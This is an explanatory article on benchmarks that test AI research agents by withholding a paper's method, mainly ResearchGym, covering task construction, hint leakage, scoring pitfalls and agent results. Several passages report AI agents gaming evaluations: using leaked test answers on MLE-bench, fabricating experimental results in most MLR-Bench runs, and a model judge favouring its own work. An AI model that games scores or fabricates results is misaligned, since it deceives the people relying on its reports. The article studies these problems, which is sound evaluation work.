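# Building AI Research Benchmarks from Published Papers by Withholding the Proposed Method

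## What is kept, what is hidden and what the agent must do

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to write code, run experiments and read the results over many steps. A program called a scaffold runs the model's tool calls, manages its memory and submits its work. To measure how much of a researcher's job such agents can do, people build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One kind of benchmark starts from a published paper. Its builders take the paper's data and code, remove what the paper contributed, and give the agent the rest. The agent must find its own method, which the builders score on the same problem and by the same measure as the original.

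Most of the papers come from machine learning, where a result usually comes down to a number that a script can recompute.

### The results table and its empty row

An empirical machine-learning paper begins with a problem, say naming the species of a bird from a photograph. The authors choose one or more datasets, here a collection of photographs with the right species attached, and a metric, here the percentage of photographs that a program names correctly. They let the program learn from one part of the data and compute the metric on another, since a program can simply memorise the pictures it learned from. For comparison they include baselines, which are earlier methods for the same problem. Then comes their own new method. All of this meets in a results table with one row per method, and the new method nearly always has the best figure, because a method that loses to its predecessors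 seldom gets into print. For the birds, with invented numbers, the table might look like this:

| Method | Photographs named correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Older method A | 76 |
| Older method B | 80 |
| New method | 84 |

In such a paper, only the bottom row of the results table depends on the new idea; the data, the metric and the older methods would exist without it. A benchmark builder keeps all of those and removes the new method, both its code and any text that hints at it. The removed method is called the withheld method, and the remaining code and data are the starter repository. The agent receives the starter repository, a description of the goal, and the results table with the bottom cell blank. To fill the cell, it has to devise a method, program it and run it, and the result should beat the best baseline.

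A script called the grader runs the agent's solution and computes its score. Careful builders take the final score from a held-out test, a set of cases that the agent never sees and gets no feedback on while working. Without one, an agent can try fifty variants and keep whichever happens to suit the test cases. The builders compare the result with the reference score, the score of the withheld method. They may copy the reference score from the paper or measure it by running the original code or a reimplementation.

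*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) was the first benchmark to implement this design in full. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended it from machine learning to databases, security, robotics and other parts of computer science.

### An agent that scores 82

Suppose an agent works on the bird task for a day and its program correctly labels 82% of the test photographs. The best baseline scores 80% and the withheld method 84%. The agent's program works better on these photographs than the best method it started from, and this result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or judgment.

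It is much less clear whether the agent had an idea. The two points might come from a new way of comparing plumage. They might also come from training the old method for longer or averaging the answers of five copies of it, which any practitioner would try. The score would be 82 either way. The paper and its code are usually public, so they may also have been in the model's training data (a problem known as contamination). The agent could then have reached 82 by imperfectly reproducing the withheld method. Somebody has to read the agent's code to find out, and even a close reading may not show where the idea came from.

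The score of 82 is better evidence of the agent's ability to run experiments. To get it, the agent had to write a working program, train it in the time allowed and produce output that the grader accepts. A good idea scores nothing if the training job crashes. But if the test holds 1,000 photographs, a two-point lead is only twenty photographs, and retraining the same program from a different random starting point might move the score by a similar amount. A good researcher would repeat the measurement, then switch off parts of the method one at a time to learn which of them helped, but the agent gets the same score whether or not it does this.

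The agent scored higher than the older method and lower than the newer one, but neither result is a fair comparison with human researchers. The people who developed the older method had older tools and did not know that four more points were possible. The agent could guess that an improvement existed, because nobody builds a task of this kind from a paper that found none. The people who developed the newer method probably had months, while the agent had a day, and their score of 84 is the best of however many things they tried before publishing.

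To average over tasks with different metrics, builders convert each result to a normalized score, and each benchmark does this differently. The choice can completely change how good a result looks. If the baseline scores 80, the reference 84 and the agent 82, dividing the agent's score by the reference score gives 98%. But the unchanged baseline would already get 95%, and an agent that made it worse and scored 79 would still get 94%. The alternative is to measure how much of the gap between baseline and reference the agent closed. A score of 82 then becomes 50%, the baseline gets 0%, and 79 becomes -25%. Real gaps can be narrower than these four points. In a continual-learning paper that Garikaparthi and colleagues used, the strongest baseline scored 86.75 and the new method 88.01.

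Scores also depend on luck, because runs (complete attempts by one agent at one task) can differ widely even when the agent is the same. Suppose that of three runs on the bird task, one scores 82, one scores 78 and one crashes. The best score among the three, called best@3, is 82, while the average is 53 if the crash counts as zero. Best@k (for k runs) shows what the agent can reach, but a user benefits from it only with a reliable way to identify the best run.

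### What earlier tests left out

Designers went to this trouble because the older tests of research agents let them avoid one part of the job or another.

In a replication test, the agent receives the method and has to make it work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from the 2024 edition of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and required them to write everything from scratch, without the authors' code. The team worked with the papers' authors to break the 20 papers down into 8,316 small requirements. A language model passed or failed each one, and the score was a weighted average of the results. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Those models are now about two years old,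 and their scores are out of date.

Where replication stands today depends on what the agent gets to start from. Rerunning released code that is known to work is no longer a challenge for the best models. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found one agent at 100% on 39 tasks of that sort, with the next four at 97.4%. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, set a harder test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference. For each paper they fixed one result in advance, the cheapest experiment that still supports the central claim. For a paper on adapting image-recognition models, for instance, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. They also sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

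- Where code, data and trained models were all public, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers.
- Where the trained models were missing and the agent had to do the training, the best agent reproduced 27%.
- Where there was no code and the agent had to write the method from the paper's description, the best agent reproduced 15%.

The 41% is far below the near-perfect scores that Nadgir and colleagues report, probably in large part because of two differences. Nadgir and colleagues drew tasks only from papers whose code someone had already confirmed would run. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the materials were available but had no person reproduce the results on the same machines, so some of the misses may be due to the paper or the hardware. The models also differed. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents, once per paper, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so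 their percentages are better read as a lower bound on what current AI can do than as its limit.

The decline in scores as less is released is more informative than the scores themselves, though each group has only about 33 papers. For the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from 41% to 27% could be chance, but the drop to 12% on papers without code is too large to be. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing allowance, so computing power was not what limited the agents. The most common process failure, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that has to invent its method cannot make this check, because nobody has published numbers for that method. Even a perfect replication score would not measure an agent's ability to invent a method, since the paper provides both the method and the target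 results.

Engineering contests leave the choice of method open. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collected 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset, and ranked agents' entries against the human leaderboards. The best combination, o1-preview with a scaffold made for Kaggle, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. Scores have since risen much higher, with a February 2026 entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* code repository at 77.8%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions.

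Some of that climb comes from leaked test answers. The 77.8% entry is marked as using known leaks, and the best unmarked entries stand at 61.3%. In a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one field in the data reveals the outcome. Using it is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. Even without leaks, an agent can win a medal without adding anything to what the field knows. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well in competitions that well-known approaches can solve, and the agents could often use newer techniques than the original competitors had. Skill at Kaggle is still useful, and much of research consists of it.

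Paper-writing tests go to the other extreme and require the agent to do everything, including coming up with the idea. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) turned 201 conference workshops into tasks. The agent reads a workshop's overview, thinks of a project, carries it out and writes the paper. There is no target score for such a paper to reach, so two language models review it for qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness. Ten experienced human reviewers agreed with a model judge about as closely as they agreed with one another. But in about 80% of cases, the coding agent had produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. Of the two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done the experimental work itself, gave that work clearly higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

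Judging ideas on paper can also mislead, because an idea that seems novel may not work well. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts studies in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Once experts had carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and the reviewers preferred the finished human projects. *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions, likewise found a mismatch between how innovative a model judge rated the agents' methods and how well those methods performed. Ideas that sound new are easy to produce, and designers who had seen these results had good reason to want a score that comes from running the method.

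*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a replication benchmark that comes close to the withheld-method design. It uses four papers with working code and removes between one and five functions from the code. The agent must rewrite the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. The agent still has the paper, with the numerical results removed. The best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none. These were early 2025 models on a tight budget of 30 minutes and one dollar per task, so the steep drop is now more interesting than the percentages.

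A side result was that agents often did fairly well without reading the paper when only one function was missing, presumably because the surrounding code showed what the function should do. The paper became important only as more code was removed. A benchmark builder who deletes the new method but leaves the surrounding code unchanged may therefore still reveal much of the method.

AutoExperiment remains a replication test because an agent passes only if its results fall within 5% of those from the original code. A much better method would fail, as would a much worse one. Garikaparthi and colleagues also withheld the paper and told the agent to score as high as it could.

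## How a paper's repository becomes a task

Building a task of this kind requires choosing a paper and removing its method from the code. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe both steps in detail for ResearchGym, including some cases they could not settle cleanly.

### From 1,387 papers to five

The team started from papers that ICLR, ICML, CVPR and ACL had singled out in 2025 for a talk, a spotlight or a highlight. ICLR and ICML cover machine learning in general, CVPR covers computer vision and ACL covers language. Only about 1–5% of submissions are singled out this way, and the team took this as a sign that the work was new and important. They used 2025 papers so that the models they tested would be unlikely to have seen them in training.

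This gave 1,387 papers, too many to read by hand. GPT-5 filled in a card for each one with the problem, the method, the datasets and metrics, a link to the code, and the computing power the experiments needed. The team told it to leave a field blank if the paper did not state the answer, and they checked 100 of the cards themselves. They then discarded surveys, theory and analysis, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, about as much as a high-end gaming card has. This left 90 papers, or 6%.

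The cards let through some papers that should have failed. When authors had not mentioned their hardware, the memory field stayed blank, and some of those papers turned out to need more than 48 GB. Models also could not reliably tell whether a paper's main metrics were objective, even with the full text in front of them. So the team assessed the 90 papers by hand and picked five, from different fields:

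- Wu, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *SD-LoRA*, teach an image classifier new categories in batches without letting it forget the old ones. The withheld method splits each change to the network into a direction and a strength, and keeps the old directions fixed.
- Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization*, work on the step that cuts text into pieces for a language model, which often chops chemical names into meaningless fragments. The withheld method trains a detector on 80,000 materials terms and uses its scores to keep such terms whole.
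- Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift*, match pictures with captions when the queries look unlike the training data. The withheld method picks out the queries and matches that most resemble the training data, and uses them to adjust a small part of the model as queries come in.
- *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) is about explaining which moments in a series of measurements led a model to its prediction. An older technique, Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps from a blank recording to the real one and adds up how strongly each reading affects the prediction along the way. The withheld method leaves random stretches of the real recording in place at the start.
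- Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, improve programs that learn by trial and error, such as one that makes a simulated leg hop. These programs learn from stored memories of earlier attempts, and the withheld method trains a generative model to produce more memories of the most useful kind.

No CVPR paper made the final five. The team also built three practice tasks, dropping the award requirement, and used them to tune their agent's prompts and time limits before the real test.

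The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, 12 of them in the materials task. Most sub-tasks repeat the same problem on another dataset or under another setting, so there are still only five separate research problems. The team named one sub-task in each task as primary and told the agent to do it first, because agents in early trials did not complete all the sub-tasks.

### What the agent receives

Garikaparthi and colleagues write a task as I = (R, T, g), where R is the starter repository, T is the task description and g is the grader. The grader turns the current state s of the agent's working folder into a list of scores, v = g(s), with one score per sub-task. The agent's main aim is to raise the primary score. A task can also have budgets for time and the cost of running the model.

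In the materials task, the grader computes F1, which combines the share of correct items that a program finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The budget is 12 hours and $10.

The agent can run the grader any number of times while it works, so the test is not strictly held out. The team allowed this because agents that could easily run a grading script made up fewer results and cheated less.

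After removing the method, the team installed the libraries the code needs. Otherwise an agent might fail because two libraries are incompatible, and its score would be a poor measure of its research. The replay task, for instance, depends on old versions of two physics simulators that are hard to get running with modern software.

They then put the withheld method back into the stripped repository and ran it. The scores came out close to the published ones. This check would expose a deletion that had damaged the data or the evaluation, and it shows that the reference score can be reached with the agent's files in a realistic amount of time. But the scores have to match very closely in a task like continual learning, where the new method beats the best baseline by 1.26 points.

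The team also confirmed that the starter code ran and that no trace of the method was left, though neither is easy to guarantee. In one run on the retrieval task, the agent never finished part of the evaluation, partly because it could not unpack model weights stored in an unusual archive format. In a run on the time-series task, the agent produced valid results on all five data splits, but the grader rejected them as incomplete because the files were in the wrong folders. These problems have little to do with finding a method, though a human researcher would have them too.

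### Taking SD-LoRA out of its own code

Removing every trace of the method proved hardest where the method was a small change to something common. SD-LoRA shows the problem well.

In the continual-learning task, an image classifier learns 100 categories in ten batches of ten. While it learns one batch, it has no access to images from earlier batches, and at the end it has to tell all 100 categories apart. If it simply trains on each batch in turn, it gets worse at the old categories, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

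Wu and colleagues build on LoRA, a popular way to adapt a large network cheaply. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a big table of numbers, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction, which it writes as the product of two thin tables:

W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. If A has ten columns and B has ten rows, LoRA trains only 15,360 numbers.

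Wu and colleagues split this correction into its overall size, which is a single number, and its direction, which is AB divided by that size. Each batch of categories gets a direction of its own. By batch t, the layer uses

W₀ + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₜDₜ

where the Ds are the directions and the αs their strengths. Training changes all the strengths but only the newest direction. The network can therefore make more or less use of what it learned earlier without overwriting it. In practice the strengths of the early directions rose quickly and those of later ones tended to fall, so the network was mostly reusing its first corrections and refining them slightly.

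In code, SD-LoRA may differ from plain LoRA only by a division, a few extra numbers and a rule about which of them to train, but these small changes matter to the result. In a test with ten batches, SD-LoRA's average accuracy over the course of learning was 82.04. When Wu and colleagues kept the separate directions but removed the adjustable strengths, it fell to 79.74, below the 80.67 of InfLoRA, the strongest earlier method in that test.

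The released code had no single SD-LoRA block that a benchmark builder could delete while leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Pieces of the method were spread across shared files and mixed in with the ordinary LoRA code. Leaving in a list of past corrections, each with its own strength, would give the method away.

Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the shared LoRA file, citing its relevance to the baselines, but noted that it might steer agents towards LoRA. LoRA is a general technique that any researcher in the field would know and use. The best baseline, InfLoRA, is itself a LoRA method, so an agent without any LoRA code would have to write some before building on it. However, an agent that finds LoRA throughout the code will probably try a variation on it.

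The task description still gives away the family of methods, because its "Hints" section includes the advice to "leverage LoRa based or inspired techniques". Only the split into directions and strengths remains hidden. The team looked at more than 20 runs on this task, and all of them used LoRA with some penalty against forgetting. They attribute such similarity to agents settling early on one approach, often influenced by the baseline code. That may be right, but in this task they had also told the agents to use LoRA or techniques inspired by it.

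### Traces in the other repositories

The other repositories needed similar decisions. In the retrieval code, the team removed the branches that carried the method's name, changed default settings that would have switched it on, and cut its new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. They also withheld some configuration files that the method shared with other parts of the code. In the time-series code, they deleted ten scripts but kept folders of earlier methods that still contained the word "our". For the materials task, they kept a file that maps chemical symbols to vocabulary, because the agent might need it. For the replay task, they kept an important component of the original program and added new wrappers around it.

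Two of the authors compared their versions of each repository line by line and settled the differences by hand. They had tried to give this job to language-model agents, which did it badly. They expected stronger models to do better because they thought removing a method should be easier than inventing one. Later benchmarks have automated much of the construction.

Even after careful cleaning, an agent can learn something about the withheld method from the baselines. InfLoRA, a baseline, belongs to the same family as the withheld SD-LoRA. In the time-series task, the withheld method is a modified form of Integrated Gradients, the strongest baseline on the main dataset. In the replay task, the best baseline, SynthER, already generates artificial memories, and the withheld method adds a way to steer the generation towards useful ones. The task description also links to SynthER's code. Researchers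 start from the best method they can find too, so it is legitimate for an agent to do the same.

The wording of the goal reveals more about the withheld method. The team prompted a model to draft each description by copying the paper's problem statement and motivation unchanged from the card. People wrote the final versions, but these stay close to the papers. Authors usually write an introduction after they have found their solution, and they describe the problem in a way that leads up to it. In the continual-learning task, for example, a good method should, according to the description, store no old pictures, add no computation when the model is in use, and train all its parts together. Wu and colleagues use these three properties as the columns of a table comparing six methods, and only SD-LoRA has a tick in all three. The grader's accuracy scores measure none of these properties.

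The description of the replay task mentions "densifying" useful experiences, and Wang and colleagues use "densification" in their abstract for what their generative model does. One agent called its method Relevance-aware Densification and another called its own Relevance-Densified Replay, although neither trained a generative model. The description also suggests focusing on moments at "critical decision boundaries", and four of the five methods that the team compared on this task did so. So the agents took ideas from the text as well as from the code, and a check for leftover code would not have caught these hints in the description.

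### What the filters leave out

The late rejections show which kinds of research are hard to turn into tasks. *SURGEON*, a paper on adapting models on small devices, had public code and modest memory needs. But its results included speed and memory use on one particular small computer, so the published baselines would not have been comparable with results from the benchmark's own machine. A paper on detecting objects in 3D scenes used more than 300 GB of data, which researchers could get only by filling in forms. Training and evaluation for another paper, on recognising when a picture belongs to none of the known categories, would not reliably have finished within 12 to 24 hours.

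The team dropped *FaithfulRAG*, a paper on getting language models to stick to the documents they retrieve, because its 7-billion-parameter models exceeded the memory limit. Compressing the models would have made them fit but changed the baseline scores. The team also dropped papers that rely on paid commercial models, because of the cost.

Some of this filtering also happens within a single paper. *TIMING* tested its method on six real-world datasets, including the hospital records in MIMIC-III. The task lists only the other five, probably because researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to use the records. The task description still gives healthcare as a reason the problem matters.

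The remaining tasks involve research with small models and public data, where results come back within hours. This favours trying many variations. If an experiment takes twenty minutes, an agent can try a dozen and keep the best, as long as it keeps its records straight. ResearchGym gives little evidence about research that needs much larger experiments, which is much of the work at the leading AI companies. There, a single experiment might take two weeks on hundreds of chips, and the hard part is deciding which one is worth the money.

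The team also meant to exclude papers that improved on the best baseline by only a point or two, since such a small gain is hard to interpret. But in three of the five tasks, the best baseline and the withheld method differ by less than two points on at least one primary score.

The continual learning task gives an agent a much narrower target than the source paper would have allowed, partly because its primary sub-task uses CIFAR-100. SD-LoRA's accuracy was 1.26 points above InfLoRA's on that dataset, compared with 6.76 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models often get wrong. The benchmark's builders may have chosen CIFAR-100 because it is small and comes with standard software.

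### The research question comes with the task

The agent starts with a question that somebody else has already asked and answered. Changing this would be much harder than loosening a filter, or using bigger models or slower experiments in a later version of the benchmark. The agent knows what problem to work on and how to measure success, and it can safely assume that a better method exists. In ordinary research, people can spend months on a question before they find that it has no interesting answer, or that they were measuring the wrong thing.

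This matters a lot for the time-series task, because its source paper changed the measure as well as the method. *TIMING* argues that the usual scores for explanations are flawed. When a test removes several readings at once, one that pushed the prediction up can cancel out one that pushed it down, so both look unimportant. The paper proposes cumulative prediction difference (CPD), a new score that adds up the size of each change in the prediction as the supposedly important readings are removed step by step.

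This changes which methods look good. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset where the readings that matter are known, the earlier method ContraLSP scores 0.851 on a standard measure of how many of them it finds, while TIMING's method scores only 0.434. On CPD, TIMING's method scores higher, with 0.208 to ContraLSP's 0.158. A researcher using only the older measure would have had little reason to pursue TIMING's method.

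On the task's primary dataset, which comes from wearable motion sensors, ContraLSP has a CPD of 0.046, plain Integrated Gradients has 0.448, and TIMING's method has 0.463. TIMING's method adds far more on some of the other datasets, but here most of the discovery was that an old technique outperforms its successors, which earlier measures had not shown. The builders give the agent CPD and a table with Integrated Gradients near the top, and withhold the method that adds the remaining 0.015.

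Garikaparthi and colleagues accept these limits for mostly practical reasons. They left out theory and analysis because judging such work requires experts, who have little time and whose verdicts are partly subjective. The record of model judges on open-ended research provides some support for this reason. They kept the experiments small so that other groups could repeat them. Some earlier benchmarks needed 640 GB of GPU memory, while these tasks need at most 12 GB. Even so, they estimate that running the whole benchmark costs over $300 in model use and about $360 in computing.

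They defend having only five tasks by pointing out that other benchmarks with long, realistic tasks have between two and seven. There are so few because reliable grading takes the most work, since each new grader has to reproduce a paper's evaluation exactly. Five problems are still not a good sample of machine learning, and one unusual result can shift their average a lot.

Using a published question also gives the designers a score that human experts reached on the same problem. If the agent chose its own question, there would usually be no such score, and somebody would have to decide whether the question had been worth asking.

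## Scores against the paper's reported results

In their main experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran the same agent three times on each of the five tasks. The agent was GPT-5 in a simple scaffold, where the model repeatedly thinks, runs a command or edits a file, and reads the output. It could search the web and download models, but the team blocked 160 addresses connected with the source papers. Each run had one GPU and was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. The team instructed the agent to keep improving its method until the time ran out.

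The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

### Three measures

The team reports three figures for each agent:

- The normalized score is the agent's score on the primary sub-task divided by the reference score, so an agent that matches the published method gets 1.0. Where the primary sub-task has two metrics, the normalized score is the average of the two ratios.
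- The completion rate is the share of sub-tasks for which the agent produced valid results, good or bad.
- The improvement rate is the share of runs in which the agent's primary score was higher than the strongest baseline's.

GPT-5's normalized score averaged 0.39 over all 15 runs. Counting only the best of the three runs on each task, it averaged 0.76.

The completion rate was low partly because the agent focused on the primary sub-task, as the team had told it to. By the team's count, 12 of the 15 runs produced a result on it. In the continual-learning task, every run finished the primary sub-task and none of the other five. Runs that finished more sub-tasks were not necessarily better. In the time-series task, one run finished five of the seven sub-tasks but scored below the baseline on the primary one. The run that beat the baseline finished only the primary sub-task.

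Runs on the same task often got very different scores. The three continual-learning runs reached 93%, 21% and 4% of the baseline's accuracy. In the replay task, the score is the total reward that a simulated hopping leg collects. Two runs ended at 196 and 229 and the third at 1,407, while the best baseline scored 3,395. The third run had earlier reached 2,915, but only from one of its random starting points.

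Money seldom limited the runs. The average run cost $4.31, and only the retrieval runs came close to $10. The team also resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. In a separate experiment, they gave the agent a hint about the withheld method, and it still did not beat the baselines.

### Claude Code and Codex

The team then tried two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Each made a single run per task, with a budget of 24 hours and $20. The table gives the normalized scores. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what an agent would get by submitting the strongest baseline unchanged.

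| Task | GPT-5, mean of 3 runs | GPT-5, best of 3 runs | Codex, 1 run | Claude Code, 1 run | Unchanged baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.403 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Materials | 0.165 | 0.494 | 0.490 | none | 0.986 |
| Retrieval | 0.626 | 0.963 | 0.966 | none | 0.976 |
| Time series | 0.635 | 1.072 | 0.171 | none | 0.960 |
| Replay | 0.141 | 0.343 | 0.497 | 0.217 | 0.828 |
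| Average | 0.394 | 0.763 | 0.621 | 0.240 | 0.948 |

All seven scores from Codex and Claude Code are below the unchanged baseline's. The closest is Claude Code's score in continual learning, where it completed every sub-task. Claude Code averaged only 0.240 overall because the team counted its three missing results as zeros, including a retrieval result they threw out for combining incompatible configurations. It averaged 0.60 on the two tasks where it had a valid score.

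The leaderboard on Garikaparthi and colleagues' project page ranks the GPT-5 agent first with 76.3%, Codex second with 62.1% and Claude Code third with 24.0%. The GPT-5 agent's score is the best of three runs, while the other two scores come from single runs. The GPT-5 agent averaged 39.4% across its runs, which would place it behind Codex, although Codex had twice the time and money. With only one run per task for Codex and Claude Code, it is hard to say which of the three is better.

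The team also tried two more specialised agents that search through a tree of possible programs. AI-Scientist-v2 got no score on most tasks. Its built-in prompts included instructions to generate synthetic data, which is no use when the task supplies real data. ML-Master had done very well on the Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench, where the solution is a single file, but these tasks require coordinated changes to many files. The poor results are therefore better evidence of how badly a scaffold can transfer to another kind of task than of how well the underlying models perform.

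All the models in this experiment date from 2025, and the leaderboard lists nothing newer. The scores measure what agents could do at the end of that year, and current models may do much better.

### The unchanged baselines would average 95%

An agent that did no research and submitted the strongest baseline for each task would top the leaderboard by a wide margin. Its normalized score would average about 0.95, because in four of the five tasks the withheld method is only slightly better than the strongest baseline.

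On the continual learning task, the agent got a high ratio even though it did worse than the strongest baseline. Its best run classified 80.42% of the test images correctly, and SD-LoRA, the withheld method, classified 88.01%, which gives a ratio of 0.91. InfLoRA, the strongest baseline, reached 86.75%. The agent was supposed to improve on InfLoRA, but its method made about 48% more errors.

The share of the gap between baseline and withheld method that the agent closed looks very different:

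(agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline) = (80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75) = −6.33 / 1.26 ≈ −5.0

In other words, the agent ended five times as far below the baseline as SD-LoRA is above it.

The published normalized score for this run, 0.943, makes the agent look even better than the underlying scores do. The task has a second metric, average accuracy during learning, on which the agent reached 93% of the reference. Averaging the ratios for the two metrics gives 0.92. The project page lists this result as 94.3% on its leaderboard and 91% in its description of the task.

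Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that many of the normalized scores above 0.9 are still worse than the baseline. They also show this with their improvement rate, which counts only runs that beat the baseline. But a reader who sees only the 0.76 may wrongly conclude that the agent is three quarters of the way to matching human researchers.

Here are the scores from the agent's best run on each task, with the share of the gap that it closed:

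| Task and metric | Strongest baseline | Withheld method | Agent's best run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning, final accuracy | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | −5.0 |
| Continual learning, average accuracy | 91.72 | 92.54 | 86.02 | −7.0 |
| Materials, macro-F1 | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 | −45 |
| Materials, micro-F1 | 83.50 | 84.90 | 42.25 | −29 |
| Retrieval, image to text | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | −0.6 |
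| Retrieval, text to image | 69.90 | 70.30 | 70.00 | +0.25 |
| Time series, CPD with averages | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | +9.4 |
| Time series, CPD with zeros | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 | −1.7 |
| Replay, reward | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | −2.8 |

The last column divides by the gap, so a modest difference becomes a huge number when the gap is tiny. An average of this column would therefore depend almost entirely on the materials task. The materials scores are also misleading, because the primary sub-task covers two datasets and no run finished both. The agent's score of about 42 is roughly what a decent result on one dataset gives when the other counts as zero.

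The agent came much closer to the baselines on the datasets it finished. One run reached a micro-F1 of 83.25 on a collection of materials-science abstracts, where a standard method gets 86.1. Another reached 82.31 on a collection about fuel cells, slightly above the same method's 80.9, though its macro-F1 was lower. The agent's methods worked fairly well but the evaluation was only half finished, so the normalized score of 0.49 does not mean that they worked half as well as the published one.

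The scores for the retrieval sub-task also combine two different tests. All three runs beat the baseline by about 3% on average at matching Flickr photographs with their captions. They lost this lead on the other test, which is to find a particular person in surveillance-style pictures from a description. One run scored far below the baseline, and another evaluated the search in the wrong direction and got no valid result. The improvement rate counts all three runs as failures.

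For most purposes, the raw scores of the agent, the baseline and the withheld method are more useful than either way of combining them. From the raw scores, a reader can see whether the agent improved on the baseline and how much the withheld method did.

### Gaps of a point or two

Most of the gaps in the table between the withheld method and the best baseline are narrow, which the team had meant to avoid. Only the replay task has a large gap, with the withheld method collecting 21% more reward.

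The primary dataset in the time-series task has a much narrower gap than some others in its source paper, as does CIFAR-100, which Wu and colleagues left to an appendix. On this dataset of motion-sensor recordings, called PAM, *TIMING*'s method improves on Integrated Gradients by 3% on one version of the metric and 5% on the other. On Boiler, a dataset of simulated faults in heating systems, it more than doubles the score on one version, from 0.752 to 1.578. An agent that rediscovered the withheld method could easily have shown this on Boiler but would have struggled to do so on PAM.

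The published difference on PAM may be due to chance. With averages, Integrated Gradients scores 0.448 (standard error 0.013) and the withheld method scores 0.463 (standard error 0.007), so the difference of 0.015 is about as large as its uncertainty. Both methods ran on the same five splits of the data, so comparing them split by split might be more conclusive. The gap in continual learning is more reliable, at nearly three times its uncertainty.

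Narrow gaps also make it easier for a run to count as an improvement by luck. The definition has no minimum margin, so an agent that reran the strongest baseline with new random seeds would score slightly above the published result about half the time, and each of those runs would count as an improvement. The team's instructions ruled this out by asking for novel methods that win by a significant margin. Still, one success in 15 is well below what an agent could get by rerunning the baseline. GPT-5 usually replaced the baseline with something worse and did not go back.

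### The run that beat the withheld method

The one success was the second of the three time-series runs. The agent's method had to rank the readings in a PAM recording by how much they mattered to a classifier that predicts the wearer's activity.

The metric is the cumulative prediction difference, or CPD:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the recording without its k most important readings, and F(xₖ) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the possible activities. The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the probability of "walking" falls by 0.3 and then rises by 0.2, both changes count, whereas comparing only the start and end would show a fall of 0.1.

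A classifier needs a value in every position, so removing a reading means replacing it. The benchmark replaces it with either an average value or zero, and reports a CPD for each. With averages, the agent scored 0.589, above the withheld method's 0.463. With zeros, it scored 0.525, below both the withheld method (0.602) and plain Integrated Gradients (0.573).

The two ratios to the withheld method, 1.27 and 0.87, average to the reported 1.07. Averaging the ratios to the baseline gives 1.115, the 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues cite in their abstract. If they had required the agent to beat the baseline on both versions of the metric, it would have succeeded in none of the 15 runs.

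The agent's lead with averages is about three times the reported uncertainty, which is too large to be noise from the five data splits. So the agent did find something that raises this score, but it is much less certain what that was.

According to the team, the agent modified Integrated Gradients, which normally measures how much each reading raised the probability of the activity that the classifier chose. The agent's version measured how much each reading raised the margin between that activity and the runner-up. For a recording that the classifier labelled "walking" but nearly labelled "climbing stairs", this picks out the readings that distinguish the two. The agent also repeated the calculation on eight copies of the recording with a little random noise added, averaged the squares of the results, and smoothed them over five neighbouring moments. Finally, it set any negative importance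 to zero to keep only readings that supported the classifier's decision.

The team considers the margin the key innovation. But in their summary of the same run, they write that the agent used the margin only for the version with zeros, and used the ordinary probability of the chosen activity for the version with averages. If that is correct, the margin did not contribute to the score that beat the withheld method, because the agent used it only on the version where the agent did worse than the baseline.

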